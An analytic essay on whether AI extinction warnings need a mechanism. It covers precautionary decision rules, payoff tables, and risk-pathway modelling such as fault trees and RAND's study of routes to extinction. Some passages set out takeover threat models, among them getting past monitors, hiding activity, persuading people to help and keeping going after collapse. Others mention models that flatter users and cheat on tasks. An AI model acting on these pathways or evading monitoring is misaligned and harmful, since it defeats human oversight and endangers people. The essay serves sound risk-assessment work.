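Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to assume safety, but his reply doesn't support his own estimate of 33%, and parts of it count against giving any estimate. The rival records of inventions and early humans show that AI has no agreed reference class, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued a year later. He also says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability. But someone equally ignorant about whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or leave everyone alone can't give all three 50%. The probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the same objection he makes to counting stories about the starship.

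He also leaves out Cowen's main reason for going ahead with AI. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't possible, because America's long calm is ending anyway and China will build the technology if America waits. Those may be good reasons, but they are forecasts about world politics, and someone who is radically agnostic about the future can't consistently rely on many such forecasts. Cowen also considers AI important. In 2026 he signed a statement, discussed in the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, which accepts that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

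### One doubtful assumption after another

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the warnings rest on a faulty method. He describes people who begin with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until they have left experience behind. This method "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals", he writes, and ignores the countless nuisances that get in the way of plans in the real world. Cowen quoted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* and called it harsh but close to his own view.

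Arithmetic supports him. If an argument has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, its conclusion is only 11% likely. Adding detail lowers the probability further, because each added step might not happen.

People who hold the capability position answer that catastrophe doesn't depend on a single chain of events. If there are k independent routes to it, each with probability q, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Ten routes at 5% each give about 40%. A reader of Cowen's challenge made a similar complaint about a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. The report is also one of the papers Cowen had dismissed.

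The reply works only for the steps on which the routes differ. All of them need an AI, or an owner, with hostile aims and the means to act. If s is the probability of everything the routes have in common, the total is

P = s × [1 − (1 − q)^k]

With s at 10%, the ten routes give a total of 4%, and adding more routes can never take it above 10%. Pinker's objection therefore has more force against the shared assumptions, especially the one about what an AI would want, than against a missing scenario. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), Pinker still called most of the doomers' scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maker. Even if he is right about every scenario so far, the shared assumptions could be true.

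### The wrong hazard

Benthall notes that when people are pressed for a mechanism, AI rarely kills anyone directly in the scenarios they describe. In one scenario it helps somebody design a supervirus, and in another a swarm of rogue AIs sets off nuclear weapons. Whether a supervirus is possible and how many people it would kill are questions for biologists, and AI researchers have not answered them.

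He then supposes that such a virus is possible. AI might let someone make it, but without AI someone would make it a little later. Anyone serious about the danger should therefore want stronger public health institutions and heavy liability for people who create such viruses by any method. He finds it odd that the warnings have caused alarm about AI but very little about governments' failure to spend money on epidemics or disarmament.

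In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall agrees with Marcus that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from.

Benthall is right that a biologist's opinion of the supervirus story is worth more than a programmer's. But the delay he treats as minor could matter a great deal. If AI brings the virus forward by thirty years, people lose thirty years in which they could have developed vaccines and better ventilation. AI could also make several hazards worse at once. A town with a propane tank and an arsonist should protect the tank, but it should also look for the arsonist, because he can move on to the timber yard. Benthall partly acknowledges this when he says that what people really fear is AI doing something humans could never have done without it. No existing science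 covers that hazard, so his method is of little use for assessing the case that worries MIRI most.

He does propose research on the fear that an AI would dominate people. Historians could study how well past attempts at domination worked, and others could examine what such a system would cost to run, who would pay for it, and how easily people could sabotage its supplies of energy and parts.

### Knowing what to stop

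Newport complains that "AI could kill all humans" gives nobody anything to act on. He thinks Hubinger was really talking about a narrow kind of agent, a program that asks a large language model (LLM) what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. Millions of programmers use agents like this without trouble. The dangerous ones, like those behind the break-ins of summer 2026, have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few limits on what they may carry out, and permission to run unsupervised for days and keep trying however often they fail. Newport says that once people describe the system this precisely, the obvious solution is for companies to stop building it, and he believes they would lose almost no revenue.

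Benthall likes the attempt but doubts that it says precisely enough how long an agent must run or how dangerous its tools must be. The claim about revenue is also doubtful, since customers have good reason to pay more for an agent that can finish a long job without help. A rule written for these agents might also not cover a superintelligence built some other way, although Newport doesn't believe LLM-powered agents will become superintelligent on their own.

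Newport's argument is still useful, partly because it supports the mechanism position less than it seems to. His four features describe what an agent can do and how much freedom it has, but not how it would kill people. If those features are enough to show what to stop, then identifying a target for action requires a well-described capability but not a mechanism.

### An argument that fits everything

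Cowen's examples of fire and the printing press suggest a further objection, that if great power with unknown effects is reason enough for alarm, people should have been alarmed by every important invention. Someone could have warned that fire would burn everything, or that printing would bring down governments, without being able to say how. A reader of Astral Codex Ten parodied the reasoning by proposing that people rush to build advanced AI in case alien warships are on their way to demolish the Earth, on the grounds that there is no evidence they aren't.

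Barnett and colleagues make the same objection by analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour from AIs because many different goals could produce it. By the same reasoning, one could distrust a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since most possible motives for sharing cookies, such as planning to poison everyone, aren't generous. But nobody reasons this way about colleagues without specific evidence against them.

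People trust a colleague's baking because they have met thousands of other people, and hardly any were poisoners. Nobody has a comparable reference class for superintelligence, so the cookie example is a weaker objection to the capability argument than it looks. Fire and printing presses don't fit that argument either, because neither has aims or can outwit the people trying to control it.

The capability argument also fits some things that turned out fairly harmless. Barnett and colleagues mention Microsoft, which is more capable than any individual and hard to switch off, yet can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time at roughly that level of power, during which people can find and correct faults. Defenders of the argument have to say how much more capable than Microsoft a system must be before it becomes dangerous, which is Andreessen's question about the danger zone.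 Until someone answers it, critics can point out that each new model has so far proved survivable. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, rejects the inference that the next one will be safe too. Not having reached a threshold yet is poor evidence that there isn't one if nobody knows where it would be.

### Who set the terms

Ball thinks that arguing about probabilities already concedes too much. In his view, the AI industry has been allowed to decide what the debate is about. It draws on old stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and it presents technical progress as a law of nature. On this account, the missing mechanism is good for business because a product seems more intelligent if nobody can say how it would kill us. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news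 cycle".

That explains why an unsupported number from a company employee could dominate the news for weeks, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. The idea is also older than the companies, as Ball acknowledges when he cites Bostrom's 2014 book, and Yudkowsky was writing about Kasparov in 2008. Marshall doesn't admire Silicon Valley, but he thinks critics who dismiss the whole idea as a scare story are relying too readily on what they already believe.

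Every side can also question the others' motives. Andreessen compares the people who warn about AI to the Baptists who supported Prohibition out of conviction and the bootleggers who supported it for profit. He counts paid safety researchers among the bootleggers. Critics can raise the same suspicion about Andreessen, because he makes his living by investing in technology companies.

### What the critics would accept

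Almost all of these critics ask for less than a full scenario. Barnett and colleagues would take the theory more seriously if it made testable predictions about existing systems. They already find some risks plausible, such as models flattering users and cheating on tasks, because today's models do both. Andreessen wants a falsifiable hypothesis and a way to tell when danger is near. Cowen would like a model published in a journal such as *Nature* or *Science*, but would settle for a lesser journal, or for a rejected paper posted online with the referees' reports so that others could judge it.

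Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with a clear explanation of its method and evidence. They say that extinction forecasts could in theory become reliable enough to use, though they don't expect this soon. In the meantime they would trust forecasts of nearer-term outcomes, such as AI's effects on jobs or military spending, because forecasters can build a track record on those. Benthall wants findings from the sciences that study viruses, bombs or power supplies, and he is building software to simulate how AI agents, firms and states might interact. Newport's standard is the easiest to meet, since he asks only for a description of the dangerous system that is clear enough for people to stop building it.

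## The case for acting with precaution when no probability can be given

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of extinction, governments still have to decide whether to let companies build superintelligence. Doing nothing is a decision to let them continue. Advocates of precaution think a government can have good reason to intervene without any estimate of the risk.

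The case for precaution relies on a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew separately in 1921. People face a risk, in Knight's sense, if they can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as they can at roulette. They face uncertainty if they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the probabilities. Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that AI may be another example. He asks whether the chance that it does horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing.

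Sometimes people can't even list the possible outcomes, which decision theorists call ignorance. The September warnings fall between ignorance and having a full list of outcomes, because the worst outcome is clear (everyone dies) but the route to it isn't. Most precautionary rules compare outcomes, so people can often apply them without knowing the route.

### The parts of a precautionary rule

The precautionary principle is a family of rules based on the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Its first major appearance in an international treaty came in 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it to control pollution, according to Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. They build on the work of the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three parts in every version:

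- a damage condition, which specifies the harm that an activity might cause;
- a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm;
- a remedy, which can be anything from more research to a ban.

If an activity meets both conditions, the remedy applies. Carter and Peterson treat this rule as the logical core of the principle. Changing either condition or the remedy can make the rule much weaker or stronger.

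The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Turner and Hartzell point out that this requires little, since a state could do nothing and still comply as long as it gave some other excuse.

A conference at Wingspread in the United States produced a stronger version in 1998. It requires precautions against any threat to human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established the causes and effects, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to show that superintelligence was safe, though only to some agreed standard and not with certainty. The lack of a detailed account would be a problem for them as well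 as for their critics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that the burden of proof also affects what people find out. A company has a reason to investigate if it must show that its product is safe, but it may prefer not to if it can sell the product until somebody proves harm.

Neither of these versions requires a mechanism, but others do. Thomas Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), quotes one under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which it could lead to catastrophe. This version calls for drastic action without requiring a probability, but people who want to use it to restrict AI would have to supply such a mechanism, which is what Coxon's readers asked for.

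Regulators often set limits without knowing how a hazard would cause harm. For example, toxicologists set a safe human dose of a chemical by dividing the dose that was acceptable in animal experiments by a safety factor, usually 100. This method depends on the animal experiments, though, and the nearest equivalent for superintelligence is testing weaker models, which may behave differently.

Knowing the mechanism of harm can also help in choosing a remedy. Turner and Hartzell ask how anyone could know which precautions would be most effective without understanding the causes involved. They distinguish between giving up an activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage and repairing it afterwards. Giving up the activity requires the least knowledge, since a superintelligence that nobody builds can't kill anyone by any route. Limiting the damage requires far more. A government that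 stockpiles vaccines, for example, must already expect a biological attack. People who can't describe the harm are therefore pushed towards giving up the activity, which is the bluntest and most expensive remedy and needs the most justification.

### Gardiner's core principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify a version of the precautionary principle that almost everyone should accept. He imagined a choice between two options. Under the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second.

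This is an application of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor rule for general use. Someone who followed it would turn down an option that pays 15 or 5 in favour of one that pays 7 or 6, giving up a large possible gain to avoid a trivial loss. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

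1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

He gives house insurance as an everyday example. Few owners know the chance that their house will burn down, but they buy insurance because they can afford the premium and could not bear to lose the house.

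Extinction clearly meets the third condition. Whether the first condition, a lack of probabilities, is met depends on who is choosing. MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90%, don't need a rule for people without probabilities, since they could already justify stopping with an ordinary calculation. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% may still want to give extra weight to the worst case, but needs a justification other than a lack of probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes the argument that people without sharp probabilities should decide as if the odds were unfavourable from the argument that people may give more weight to worse outcomes even when they know the odds.

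The second condition is much harder to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Defenders of precaution can reply that a delay only postpones those gains. That is true for humanity as a whole, but someone who dies of cancer during the delay won't benefit from a cure AI finds later.

The fourth condition brings back the dispute about mechanisms, because people have to decide what makes a threat credible. Hopster writes that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful", and notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent, analogy, precision and simplicity. The capability argument is fairly strong on analogy, given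 what humans have done to other animals, but weak on precision. Resnik insists that plausibility differs from probability, so a threat could meet his standard even if nobody could say how likely it was.

But such a standard is hard to set at a useful level. If any hint of danger is enough, every new technology qualifies. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the rule requires strong evidence, it no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. Replacing plausibility with a minimum probability doesn't help. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, considers a rule that would protect any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. He finds it unworkable because nobody can say with confidence whether a given AI meets that threshold.

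*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's project, arguing that several practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about precaution better than his single rule does. If so, precaution about AI could be reasonable even if it did not meet Gardiner's conditions, but its supporters would still have to say which practice they recommend.

### Build now or delay

A small example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose a government must either let a company build a superintelligence now or make it wait ten years while researchers work on safety. The payoffs below are invented, and zero stands for life as it is today.

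| | The company could control it now | The company could not control it now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Delay | 60 | 40 |

Delay is worth less than 100 because the benefits come later. It is worth only 40 in the right-hand column because the research succeeds but proves expensive.

Call the probability of the right-hand column p. The expected value of each option is its average payoff, weighted by probability:

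Build now: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

Delay: 60(1 − p) + 40p = 60 − 20p

Building now and delaying have equal value when p is about 3.7%. If p is 1%, building now is worth 89 and delaying is worth 59.8, so the government should build. If p is 10%, building now is worth −10 and delaying is worth 58, so it should wait. Serious forecasters disagree about p by more than the difference between 1% and 10%.

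Someone who follows maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option, −1,000 and 40, and so chooses to delay. They would delay even if p were one in a billion, which is why Gardiner reserves the rule for people who have no reliable probabilities.

Minimax regret is another rule that works without probabilities. The regret of an option is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same column. Building now has a regret of 0 in the left column and 1,040 in the right, while delay has 40 in the left and 0 in the right. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, so the government again delays.

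The government may not need either rule if it knows even a little about p. If it is confident only that p is above 5%, delay has the higher expected value across the whole range. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and he recommends looking for options that are better at every point in the range. If p could be anything from 0.1% to 50%, the method fails because no option is better throughout. Sunstein considers it arbitrary to fall back on even odds.

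The table also leaves out Cowen's worry that China will build the technology if America waits. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which the company could control a superintelligence but a careless rival will build an uncontrollable one during the delay. In that case, building now has a payoff of 100 and delay has a payoff of −1,000. Maximin then gives a tie, because both options have a worst outcome of −1,000. The largest regret is 1,040 for building now and 1,100 for delay, so building is narrowly better under minimax regret, though a small change to the invented payoffs would reverse that.

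If q is the probability of the careless rival, delay has the higher expected value only when

p > 0.037 + 0.98q

The government would have to think that its own company posed a greater danger than the rival, by roughly three or four percentage points. It could perhaps judge which danger was greater without a good estimate of either, but it would need evidence about both.

Supporters of precaution also disagree about which rule expresses it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the chemical would do some harm to animals that drank the water. The lake might also recover by itself, or die whatever anyone did. He valued the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Under maximin, people should leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is −17 if they add the chemical and −12 if they don't. Under minimax regret, they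 should add it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people forgo.

### Sunstein's version for catastrophic harm

Sunstein considers what he calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which officials would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks whose probability they can't estimate. He thinks that whether they take those steps should depend on how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and on what they would lose by eliminating the worst case.

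He gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would lead officials to ban it, but that would be foolish if losing $10 million didn't matter much. If the worst case were the death of millions and the benefits were modest, a ban would make much more sense. Officials can therefore do a crude cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, as long as they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

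This rule requires no mechanism for the harm, but it requires a good idea of the size of the benefits. The benefits of superintelligence are nearly as uncertain as the harms, since they include cures that nobody has discovered. A critic who refuses to count a catastrophe without a description of how it would happen should require the same detail before counting the cures.

Sunstein also considers several objections to using maximin under uncertainty. One is that the argument is trivial, because people should obviously eliminate a possible catastrophe if doing so costs them almost nothing. He agrees, but adds that real precautions rarely cost so little. Economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that they are assuming people know the odds, when the rule is meant for situations in which the odds are unknown.

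Milton Friedman went further and denied any difference between risk and uncertainty, since people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. The objection he takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give some range for the chance of catastrophe, perhaps 1% to 5%. In the example above, the government still couldn't choose by expected value, because that range includes the break-even point of 3.7%.

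Gardiner thought his principle applied well to genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster argued similarly about nuclear power. Sunstein finds both examples badly out of date.

### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein's best-known objection is to strong versions of the precautionary principle. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he argued that such a principle gives no guidance because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". If a possible harm is enough to rule something out, then a ban on superintelligence is ruled out too, because it could prevent the technology from saving lives or leave a more reckless country to develop it.

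The problem is especially clear in a version that Martin Peterson, Carter's co-author, formulated in 2003. It requires people to rule out, before they choose, any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. In the example with the careless rival, the government would have to rule out both building and delay, which would leave it with no options.

The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the most useful reply, adding the requirement that a precautionary rule must not prohibit the precaution it recommends. People first choose how much safety they want, then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that lets them apply the rule consistently. They then choose the least burdensome of the remaining precautions.

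If the mere possibility of disaster counts against both building a superintelligence and delaying it, Steel would have the government require stronger evidence of danger until only one option is ruled out. This prevents paralysis only if the evidence for one danger is stronger than the evidence for the other. Supporters of a pause therefore have to explain why a superintelligence is a more credible threat than a rival who ignores the pause, and their opponents have to argue the reverse. Neither side needs a full scenario, but each has to show more than that disaster is possible.

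### Whether precaution is coherent

Peterson has also argued that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent when stated precisely. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's proof. The proof concerns a rule that forbids choosing an option if it is more likely than another to lead to catastrophe, but excludes neither option if the two are equally likely to do so.

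Suppose two plans for AI each carry a 1% chance of extinction. The first also has a 60% chance of causing a recession and a 39% chance of causing a boom, and the second reverses those two chances. Anyone would choose the second, in line with the ordinary principle that, other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better. But the precautionary rule excludes neither plan, so nobody can consistently hold both that rule and the ordinary principle.

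The obvious repair is to drop the clause about ties and let ordinary considerations break them. Peterson has a second proof against a version without that clause, but it further assumes, roughly, that a small enough change in the chance of catastrophe can be balanced by a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes. People who put avoiding catastrophe before everything else will reject this assumption, but they must then be willing to give up any ordinary benefit, however large, for the slightest reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

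Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson's proofs miss the cases that matter most, in which people can't compare how likely or how bad the outcomes are. Stewart shows that the contradiction remains even if many outcomes can't be compared. He argues that any plausible precautionary rule would imply something like Peterson's when people can compare likelihoods. Gardiner's rule avoids this problem because its first condition limits it to cases without reliable likelihoods. The rule is therefore narrow, and people must switch to another one as soon as they learn enough about the odds.

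### Mere possibilities

The weakest knowledge condition requires only that a catastrophe be possible. Under what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, people should take precautions against any activity that might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe. He compares this principle with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from unbelief is so great. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Manson raises a similar objection to the catastrophe principle, which is that any precaution might also lead to catastrophe in the long run. For example, a pause in AI development might prevent an invention that would have stopped a plague.

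Hansson has proposed tests that separate serious possibilities from idle ones. In the test of opposite effects, people ask whether the same action could just as plausibly have the opposite result. In the test of alternative causes, they ask whether the harm could just as plausibly happen without the action. If the answer to either is yes, the possibility gives no reason to choose one course over the other. He also gives more weight to possibilities that involve something new, have no clear limits in space or time, or disturb a complex system.

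Superintelligence has those further features to a high degree. Nothing like it has existed, it could copy itself anywhere, and extinction is permanent. The test of alternative causes is also fairly easy to pass, because although a nuclear war or a plague could kill huge numbers of people without AI, neither would actively prevent the survivors from recovering.

Hansson's test of opposite effects is the difficult one. It requires a reason to think harm more plausible than benefit, though not a mechanism for the harm. A superintelligence might save humanity from a catastrophe instead of causing one, and someone who knew nothing else would have no reason to think either more plausible. MIRI's reason for expecting harm is that most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for people, so whether the argument passes the test depends on whether that premise is sound.

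### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields medal in 2026, has given up mathematical research to work on AI safety and has founded an institute for mathematicians who want to help. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he joined the institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He gives an example of how much a small change in probability can matter when the stakes are large. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

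The calculation multiplies a reduction of 0.001 in the risk of extinction by a world population of about 8.3 billion. The result is the same whether the total risk is 1% or 50%, so Gowers only needs to know how much the mathematicians would reduce it. If the reduction were one in a million, they would still save an expected 8,300 lives or so, more than most doctors save in a career. But nobody could measure a change that small, or be sure that the work would not increase the risk by helping companies build more powerful systems.

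The same thing happens in the payoff table if extinction is worse than −1,000. At −1,000,000, delay is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. As the loss grows, the threshold approaches zero, until any possibility that someone can't rule out justifies delay.

Yudkowsky called the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't be absolutely certain he is lying. However small a probability you give his story, he can threaten enough people to make paying look worthwhile. If a method of reasoning leads you to pay anyone who makes a big enough threat, there must be something wrong with it.

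Many people would ignore probabilities below some level. Carter and Peterson include such a minimum among the requirements for precaution and name it after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. But people can divide a large risk into small ones. If a million laboratories each ran an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, each could claim to be below the minimum, although together they would be more likely than not to end it.

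Another reply is that a claim should become less believable as the promised number of victims grows. This works well against the mugger, who can make that number as large as he likes. It is less relevant to Gowers, who counts only the people alive today.

The comparison with Pascal's mugging also fails when someone has good grounds for estimating a 10% risk, because 10% is not a tiny probability. It is stronger when someone retreats from 10% to "you can't prove it's zero" and still recommends the same action, because the recommendation then rests entirely on the size of the harm.

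### Precaution in international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to act. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and argue that it began in environmental law but now covers any threat to humanity's existence. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which they think obliges states to protect people from such threats as well as to refrain from killing. On their view, a state may not delay regulating AI merely because scientists disagree about whether it could cause extinction.

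They acknowledge that scientists don't agree on the probability, and say that most experts who warn of the risk don't claim it is high. The argument relies instead on general agreement that the risk is not zero. That premise is too weak, because the risk of almost anything is not zero, and Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle would apply.

Advocates of precaution have better support in the number of specialists who take the danger seriously. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, more than a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such expert opinion could help show that the threat is credible without explaining how the harm would happen, though critics such as Marcus would ask what the researchers know about how people might die.

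Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. This dispute affects which remedies the principle would require. The Rio Declaration's wording covers only cost-effective measures, so a government could accept a duty to regulate and still argue that the duty doesn't require a ban on superintelligence. Existing AI laws, which Druzin and colleagues consider too piecemeal to address extinction, might satisfy one reading of the duty and fall far short of another.

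## The case for a partial account of the harm

A government that accepted a legal duty to act on AI would still have to decide which systems to restrict and which safeguards to require. Many risk analysts think it could do so with only a partial account of the harm. It would need an outline of each main type of pathway to harm, clear enough for people to check whether the steps could really happen.

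An outline is also safer to publish than a detailed scenario, because it gives an attacker very little help. A workable plan for causing a catastrophe is an information hazard, meaning true information that could do damage if it spread.

### How an assessment runs

The method comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a nuclear disaster from the chances of many smaller failures. It used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a loss of cooling water, and works forward, branching wherever a safety system might or might not work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws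 on a workshop of 22 experts, takes the study as an inspiration. It warns, however, that the study relied on analysts being able to say in advance how a reactor might fail, which is much harder for a system that can attempt almost any task.

An assessment of AI starts with a list of hazards, which are usually things a system can do, such as finding flaws in software. Analysts then sketch how each hazard could lead to harm. For example, an AI agent might break into the computers that control a country's electricity and cause a blackout lasting weeks, leading to deaths from cold, thirst and untreated illness.

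Next, the analysts look for barriers, which are anything that could stop the harm along the way. The company running the agent may limit what it can reach, and its monitors may notice the attack. Engineers may be able to run the grid by hand, and hospitals may have generators. For each barrier, the analysts ask what abilities the agent would need to get past it, and whether any existing system has them. They may find that agents can already break in but can't stay hidden for long, in which case monitoring is the barrier to strengthen.

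Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step needs its own evidence. Showing that an agent could cause a blackout doesn't show that the blackout would last, and even a very long one wouldn't kill everyone. They therefore separate catastrophes from permanent outcomes, by which they mean extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. In simplified notation, the probability of a permanent outcome is

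P = C × (1 − Q) + G

C is the probability of a catastrophe, Q is the probability that humanity avoids any permanent outcome if the catastrophe happens, and G is the probability of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe, for example if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these. If C were 10% and Q were 90%, catastrophes would add 1 percentage point to the total probability of a permanent outcome. Good evidence for the 10% alone would therefore not support a 10% chance of extinction.

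Analysts can also give each barrier a probability of failing, but they have to combine these probabilities carefully. Suppose an agent must get past three barriers, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. But the company might use copies of one AI model to run all three, so a single flaw could disable them together. If such a flaw disables them one time in fifty, the chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%, 21 times the original figure. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too.

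### Sorting the pathways

Analysts need a way to divide up pathways before they can test them. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* because so many people respond to warnings of extinction by asking "But how?" They consider futures in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort them by who intended the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, the AI itself, or no one.

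Each category comes with a story. In the story about states, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically, and a series of reprisals becomes a world war that nobody can stop. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels then become more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people starve.

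These five categories cover every case of killing, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. But a classification can be complete without explaining the deaths. A coroner could class every death as natural, accidental, suicide or murder without knowing what caused any of them. The categories are more useful for choosing safeguards. An agreement between states to keep people in charge of retaliation might prevent the drone war, but it would do little about a terrorist group. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities and propose no solutions. They also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, since that involves no killing.

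Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, instead divides the subject into six types of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event that releases it and the consequence, then looks for places to intervene. To reduce the danger of a biological attack, for example, people could limit what AI design tools can do or prepare to contain an outbreak.

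This works least well for sudden loss of control, the danger that most worries MIRI. Chin observes that people who warn of this danger typically don't describe a physical route to catastrophe, and takes the example pathway from a work of fiction. Almost all the safeguards against that pathway apply before anyone has built a superintelligence, and the main one is halting development in time.

Chin compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 military coup in Chile. The coup shows that an organised group can overthrow an established government quickly and keep power for years. But the Chilean army already had soldiers and weapons, so a pathway for AI would have to include a way for it to get the equivalent.

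### RAND's test of three routes

The RAND study of AI and extinction is an example of sceptics trying to fill in the steps. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explained in Scientific American that his team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team then examined how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone.

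The team had expected to find no credible route to extinction but found two, both extremely difficult. It thought some people would probably survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought an AI could probably bring about a deadlier pathogen, but the pathogen would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, though industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide might not.

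From this work the team identified four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed.

The last requirement is an example of inferring a capability from a barrier. If isolated survivors are the final barrier, the AI must be able to keep acting when nobody is left to maintain its power supply.

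The first requirement is more doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible for an AI that uses a weapon against people. But nobody in Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland has extinction as an objective, and MIRI's argument doesn't require that objective either.

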